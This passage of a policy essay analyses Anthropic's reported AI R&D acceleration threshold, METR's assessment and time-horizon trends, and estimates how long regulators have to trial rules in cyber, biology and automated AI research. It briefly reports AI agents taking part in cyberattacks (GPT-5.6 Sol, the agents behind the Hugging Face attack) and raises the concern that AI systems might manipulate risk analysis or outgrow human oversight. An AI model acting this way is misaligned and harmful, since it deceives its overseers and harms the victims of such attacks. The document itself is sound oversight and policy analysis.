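METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's judgment deserves considerable trust because it saw the data and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. But both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret the evidence, and independent experts can't help interpret it without seeing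 it.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

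It is reasonable to keep a roadmap for faster research from competitors, since the problem would get worse if every developer followed it. But that is no reason to withhold the details from a government body that can protect secrets. The blogger thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods, if they had staff who could understand it.

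### Why benchmark trends lag behind the research

In the filing, Anthropic said much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators". Researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a training run, wait for the run to finish and test the result. One strong model could be a fluke, so they need several before they can be confident the trend has changed, and by then the faster research has been going on for months.

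Averaging over a year adds to the delay. If the pace of progress rose steadily during the year from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate, the average would be 1.9 times the old rate. A company could therefore end the year well above double its old pace while its benchmark trend was still below double. If the pace had instead jumped early in the year and then stayed level, the same average would mean that the pace had not yet doubled.

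On 2 November, Anthropic added to the filing that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Counting only observed results would repeat that mistake, so it makes sense for the policy to count expected ones too. The policy would be easier to trust if Anthropic also had to publish the forecast, perhaps as a range for its index on a given date, so that others could compare it with what happened.

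The trend may also overstate the change. METR warned that the index focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, where models tend to do best, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to a normal pace. METR also thought it could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks sped up progress further.

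### Evidence that the gains are smaller

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam accepts that Anthropic's public models have improved faster, but thinks that much of this came from catching up with its rivals, which fits the point about a slow start. Catching up is usually easier than advancing the frontier because others have already shown what works. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that a good part of the speedup probably reflects money and other resources going in at a faster rate, though they do not settle what share AI contributed.

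This is compatible with METR's finding about computing power, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, staff or data. METR had information on several of these inputs and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, so its judgment deserves more weight than an analysis based on public data. The catch-up explanation also fits released models better than it fits METR's comparison with Anthropic's own earlier rate. But a company that starts behind may have more easy improvements left to make, and that would affect internal models too.

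Naam's main objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in actual research. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability indexes and METR's time horizons are roughly six to nine hours, which is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

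He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If benchmark scores improve faster than performance at work, an index based on benchmarks could show a doubling that has not happened in the laboratory. That would undermine at least the public evidence for Anthropic's determination.

In OpenAI's November report on its own research, success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, though results were very uneven across types of work. A measure with an 80% reliability threshold can miss this substantial improvement. The unevenness still supports part of Naam's argument, because the slowest kinds of work can hold back a project even when AI has made the others much faster.

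Success rates from real work are also hard to compare over time, because staff choose which tasks to give an AI agent and will probably give it harder ones as it improves. The success rate could then stay level while the agent became much more useful. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their tasks stay the same, but they leave out much of what makes real research difficult.

AI can speed up research even if it often fails. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch, the average task takes 1.75 hours of their time, which is about 1.7 times as fast as working without the agent. The saving is smaller when errors are hard to spot, as they often are in research. Low reliability is therefore strong evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but much weaker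 evidence against the acceleration METR reported.

METR agrees that AI cannot yet replace Anthropic's researchers. It understood that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic staff told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people. They also described "signs of life" suggesting that more autonomous contributions could come soon, but these are early reports from people working on the technology, and most of the evidence is not public.

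METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would be a significant bottleneck to acceleration in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Before the assessment, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise makes the result more persuasive, but it also suggests that experts are not yet good at predicting such acceleration.

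### What followed the determination

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still assessing the data and the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy does not require it to stop training. It plans to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that departs from its stated principles. It also plans regular tests of how its models behave, better internal searches for jailbreaks, and ambitious security research, some of which it had started by April.

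The records are meant to address the danger, described in Anthropic's filing, that its development process could become too difficult for any person or group to understand and control. Using AI to search the records partly recreates that problem. METR already faced it when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which that model had taken part. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry meet very high standards of evidence at this stage, because AI systems may be doing much of the risk analysis and might be able to manipulate it.

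On 30 November, 20 days after the determination, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The company had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before starting it. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

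Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The repairs are reassuring, but the number of issues raises some concern about how secure the systems were before, although Amodei considered it typical of what AI was finding across the industry.

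The delay was at least six weeks. If Anthropic otherwise kept improving its models at twice the old rate, losing six weeks in a year would reduce its average for that year to about 1.8 times the old rate. The effect is probably smaller, because other research can continue while pre-training waits. Still, Amodei noted that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so losing six weeks matters. It is also more than thezvi expected based on the October filing, which he read as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry did.

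Amodei also announced that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to improve future models' capabilities. Staff can use the model for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Older models remain available throughout, so the company gives up only the extra help the new model would have provided.

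He wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for any new model with significantly greater capabilities. His proposal would also require risk assessments before training, give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and let regulators block training or internal use when the risk is unacceptable. Currently, Anthropic decides whether it has met the threshold, how much of the evidence to publish, and how long to wait.

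## How long a rehearsal period could last

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would give regulators time to examine one new model. Trying out a rule takes much longer, because lawmakers have to write it, companies have to operate under it, and then someone has to fix its problems. Whether this can be finished within the low-stakes window depends on how long those steps take, how fast models improve, and how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

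### How fast capability grows

METR's time horizon is the best-known estimate of how fast AI agents improve. It works much like AISI's measure for hacking, but it covers software and research tasks and usually requires a 50% success rate instead of 80%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers timed people with relevant expertise on these tasks, then gave models the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long. The model itself may finish much sooner.

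The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on the period measured. METR's original estimate, based on data starting in 2019, was a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024. Several estimates made after the original are close to four months, including AISI's, which used METR's data. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 3-fold at the seven-month rate, 8-fold at the four-month rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

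The 89-day rate is the least reliable of the three. It covers a short period, and METR calculated it before a March 2026 correction that lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

The growth rate is still better established than the horizon of any particular model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, including from failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the estimate.

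The horizons of the best models are especially uncertain because METR began to run out of tasks that those models could not do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

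Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can take a month away from their jobs. In the January version, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR scored every task automatically and that few had a penalty for a single mistake. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the gap between tidy and messy tasks is still a reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office.

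Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is weak evidence of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

How much this matters for misuse depends on what an attacker loses by failing. A criminal who can attack a hundred companies may not mind failing at fifty of them, but someone who loses weeks of laboratory work to each mistake needs much better advice. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger for biology than for cyberattacks.

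### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

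Going from 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours (a working week) with Astra in September would mean a doubling about every four months. The new rate is therefore plausible, although METR used different tasks for the two estimates.

This is evidence against a slowdown that some people had expected. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January revision, argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and that they could not keep increasing it so quickly once it took up a large share of their total. The post's best guess was that the pace would fall in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling in 2027. The pace doesn't seem to have fallen by November, though a seven-month doubling in 2027 is still possible.

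METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so progress on coding may carry over slowly to choosing a research direction. Nobody has an estimate of the doubling time for judgment, and it could be much longer than four months.

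### How soon open models catch up

Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable (open-weight) models lag the best closed models by about four months in general capability. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months in cyber capability.

Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in April 2026. Adding AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind suggests that one would match this ability between August and November 2026. Those months have passed, but nobody appears to have published a test in which an open-weight model completed the attack. Open-weight models may not be able to do it yet, nobody may have run the test with enough tokens, or someone may have kept a successful result private. The lag is also an average over many tasks, and open-weight models may take longer to catch up on a 32-step attack than on short problems. The forecast is therefore unconfirmed,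 but the lack of a published result is only weak evidence against it.

Secrecy inside the companies can make the lag look shorter than it is. By October 2026, Anthropic had trained three models that it had not released, so some capabilities exist for months before outsiders can start measuring the lag. Those months give the developer extra time to prepare defenses.

An attacker also needs enough computing power to run an open model, which is a real obstacle for an individual but a small one for a criminal business. Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines while recovering from the July attack.

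### How long a rule takes

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, a wait of *w* months before a rule applies lets it grow by a factor of 2^(*w*/*d*). The table applies this to five rules, four of which governments or companies have already adopted:

| Rule | Wait after adoption | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord: hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 | 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
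| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from 1 January 2027 | About 9 months | 2.4-fold | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| First EU high-risk duties, due 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 5-fold | 16-fold | 44-fold |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, most measures | 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold | 70-fold |
| Later EU high-risk duties, due 2 August 2028 | 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | 300-fold |

The waits for the EU duties are counted from July 2026, when an amendment postponed them, according to a National Law Review report that month. The EU passed the original law in 2024, so companies will have had about four years' notice of the later duties. The duties mostly concern sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, and would do little about weapons or cyberattacks, but they are an example of how long a large jurisdiction can take to bring AI rules into force.

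The 18-month delay comes from the draft SAFE AI Act, an American bill that Transformer described on 4 December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Suppose lawmakers designed it around models that can do a week of human work. By the time most of it applied, the best models could do tasks of about six weeks at the seven-month rate, five months at the four-month rate, or more than a year at the 89-day rate.

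Task length does not measure danger, so a model with a horizon 70 times as long may be no better at the particular thing a rule is meant to prevent. Equal multiples of task length are also not equally hard for models to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 70-fold calculation shows only that officials would be applying the rule to models very different from the ones they had studied.

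A duty to report serious incidents or publish a safety framework can stay useful as models improve, while a fixed list of tests goes out of date. This is a reason to favor Karnofsky's proposal for a law that requires disclosure and audits but leaves the details open.

A rehearsal also requires time to learn from the rule. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, starts in 2028, so nobody can learn from those audits before then. If a law takes effect 18 months after it passes and regulators then watch it for a year, two and a half years will have gone by. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time. Passing the first version and then the revision would add months or years.

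Even people who only describe the technology struggle to keep up with it. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why they had updated their first *International AI Safety Report* after nine months. Between January and August of that year, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

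Voluntary rules take effect much faster. OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring of its test runs within weeks of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the White House accord gives companies three months to hire auditors. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and hiring an auditor is only the first step toward an audit.

### Reasons to expect a longer window

The Faster, Please! piece *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over important work. Slow adoption gives regulators more time to deal with accidents in ordinary companies. It gives less protection against criminals, who don't need a compliance department's approval to use AI, and almost none inside AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in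 October 2026, at list prices, up 62% from September, according to the company's *Research acceleration*.

OpenAI's data also support a slower timeline, because agents' success varies so much by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, their success rate rose quickly, from 13% in March to 35% in October, but people still have to finish most of those tasks.

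Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmark-based estimates and OpenAI's real research tasks, which also suggests a longer window. A constant gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

Defenses can improve too. In late November, thezvi noted in *AI #196* that the United States had adopted a national policy for nucleic acid screening, in which companies check synthetic DNA and RNA orders for dangerous sequences. Screening is promising because it applies at the step where an attacker needs actual material and good advice is not enough. How much time it adds will depend on whether every supplier complies, including those abroad.

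Pauses add time more directly. If every leading company lost six weeks, as Anthropic did when it postponed its next training run, the horizon would grow 18-fold over an 18-month wait at the four-month doubling rate, instead of 23-fold. A pause by one company achieves less because its rivals keep going. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

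Expert forecasts differ by decades. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of the most alarmed:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027.
- Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months kills very large numbers of people or that the government is overthrown.
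- Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

These people know the field well, and some have seen evidence that isn't public. But they belong to a small community (Christiano and Cotra are married). Mother Jones reports that even within it, most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect artificial general intelligence much later. In a survey from April and May 2026, their median date was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, and superforecasters gave 2047. The institute used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

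The two sets of forecasts answer different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. A model can break into company networks long before it can do every office job, so someone can accept the 2050 date and still think the low-stakes window in cybersecurity is nearly closed. The later dates matter more for automated research, where the worst outcomes depend on AI replacing people in many kinds of work.

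### Estimates for each domain

For cyber and biology, a simple estimate of the time left is the time until a frontier model has the dangerous capability plus the open-weight lag. This assumes that the developer's safeguards hold until an open model catches up, so a serious jailbreak or theft of the model would shorten the time left. For automated research, the lag does not matter, because a developer can use its best model internally before anyone else has it.

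In cyber, frontier models already have the capability, so the rehearsal period lasts only until open models catch up. By AISI's estimate of the lag, open models should have been able to attack small, weakly defended networks by some point between August and November 2026. If the true lag is twice as long, they will reach that level between December 2026 and June 2027.

For the better-protected network in AISI's "Zero Energy" test, the count starts in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Adding AISI's lag gives January to April 2027, and doubling the lag gives May to November 2027. The real dates for well-defended organizations are probably later, because Astra had a head start in that test and no security team was defending the network. After any of these dates, victims could still restore their systems from backups, but developers could no longer hold the capability back, so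 there would be no chance to repair a bad rule before the damage spread.

The shortest estimate for biology is that no rehearsal time remains. OpenAI now states that its best models meet its High threshold, and Anthropic thinks its own have probably crossed CB-1. If those judgments are correct and a novice can use the models' help to make a working weapon, a single failure of the filters could cause irreparable harm, even before an open model can give the same help.

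The long estimate starts from the Active Site trial, which found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no significant benefit. About 18 months have passed since then. If models need another 18 months to make a large difference in the laboratory, that would happen in mid-2028, and adding Epoch AI's four-month lag gives about October 2028. The second 18 months is a guess, and the date could be years later if practical skill is as hard to replace as Olvera thinks.

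For automated research, the calculation needs a point at which people would struggle to oversee what the AI is doing. One reasonable choice is a model that can complete a six-month research project, about 1,000 working hours, without help. That is 25 times the 40-hour horizon METR reported in November, or 4.6 doublings:

- At 89 days per doubling, models would get there in about 14 months, in early 2028.
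- At four months per doubling, it would take 19 months, until mid-2028.
- At seven months per doubling, it would take 33 months, until the second half of 2029.

Adding Naam's 33-fold gap to the four-month case moves the date to early 2030. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, however, the doubling time will shrink and all these dates will be too late. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic puts full self-improvement less than a year away. There are signs that this speedup has started. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the system card, which thezvi quotes. But the under-a-year estimate looks too short, because the models showed poor judgment in METR's new tests and a six-month project requires many decisions that no automatic test can check.

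| Domain | Short estimate | Long estimate | What the long estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, weakly defended networks | Already over | June 2027 | Open models take twice as long to catch up as AISI estimates |
| Cyber, better-protected networks | January 2027 | November 2027 | The same |
| Biology | Already over | October 2028 or later | Models need at least 18 more months to help novices much, and filters hold until then |
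| Automated AI research | During 2027 | Early 2030 or later | Four-month doublings, and a constant 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real research |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, and regulators would have a year of experience with it by July 2029. Both cyber windows would have closed before the law took effect, even on the long estimates. In biology, the law would apply for about three months before the October 2028 date. Lawmakers would have time to revise the law after a full year's trial only on the long estimate for automated research, which would give them about seven months.

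Rules that companies or agencies can revise every three months fit much better. If the first round began in December 2026, there would be time for about three rounds before the latest cyber date, seven before October 2028 and a dozen before early 2030. The short estimates leave time for perhaps one to four rounds in automated research and none in the other two domains.
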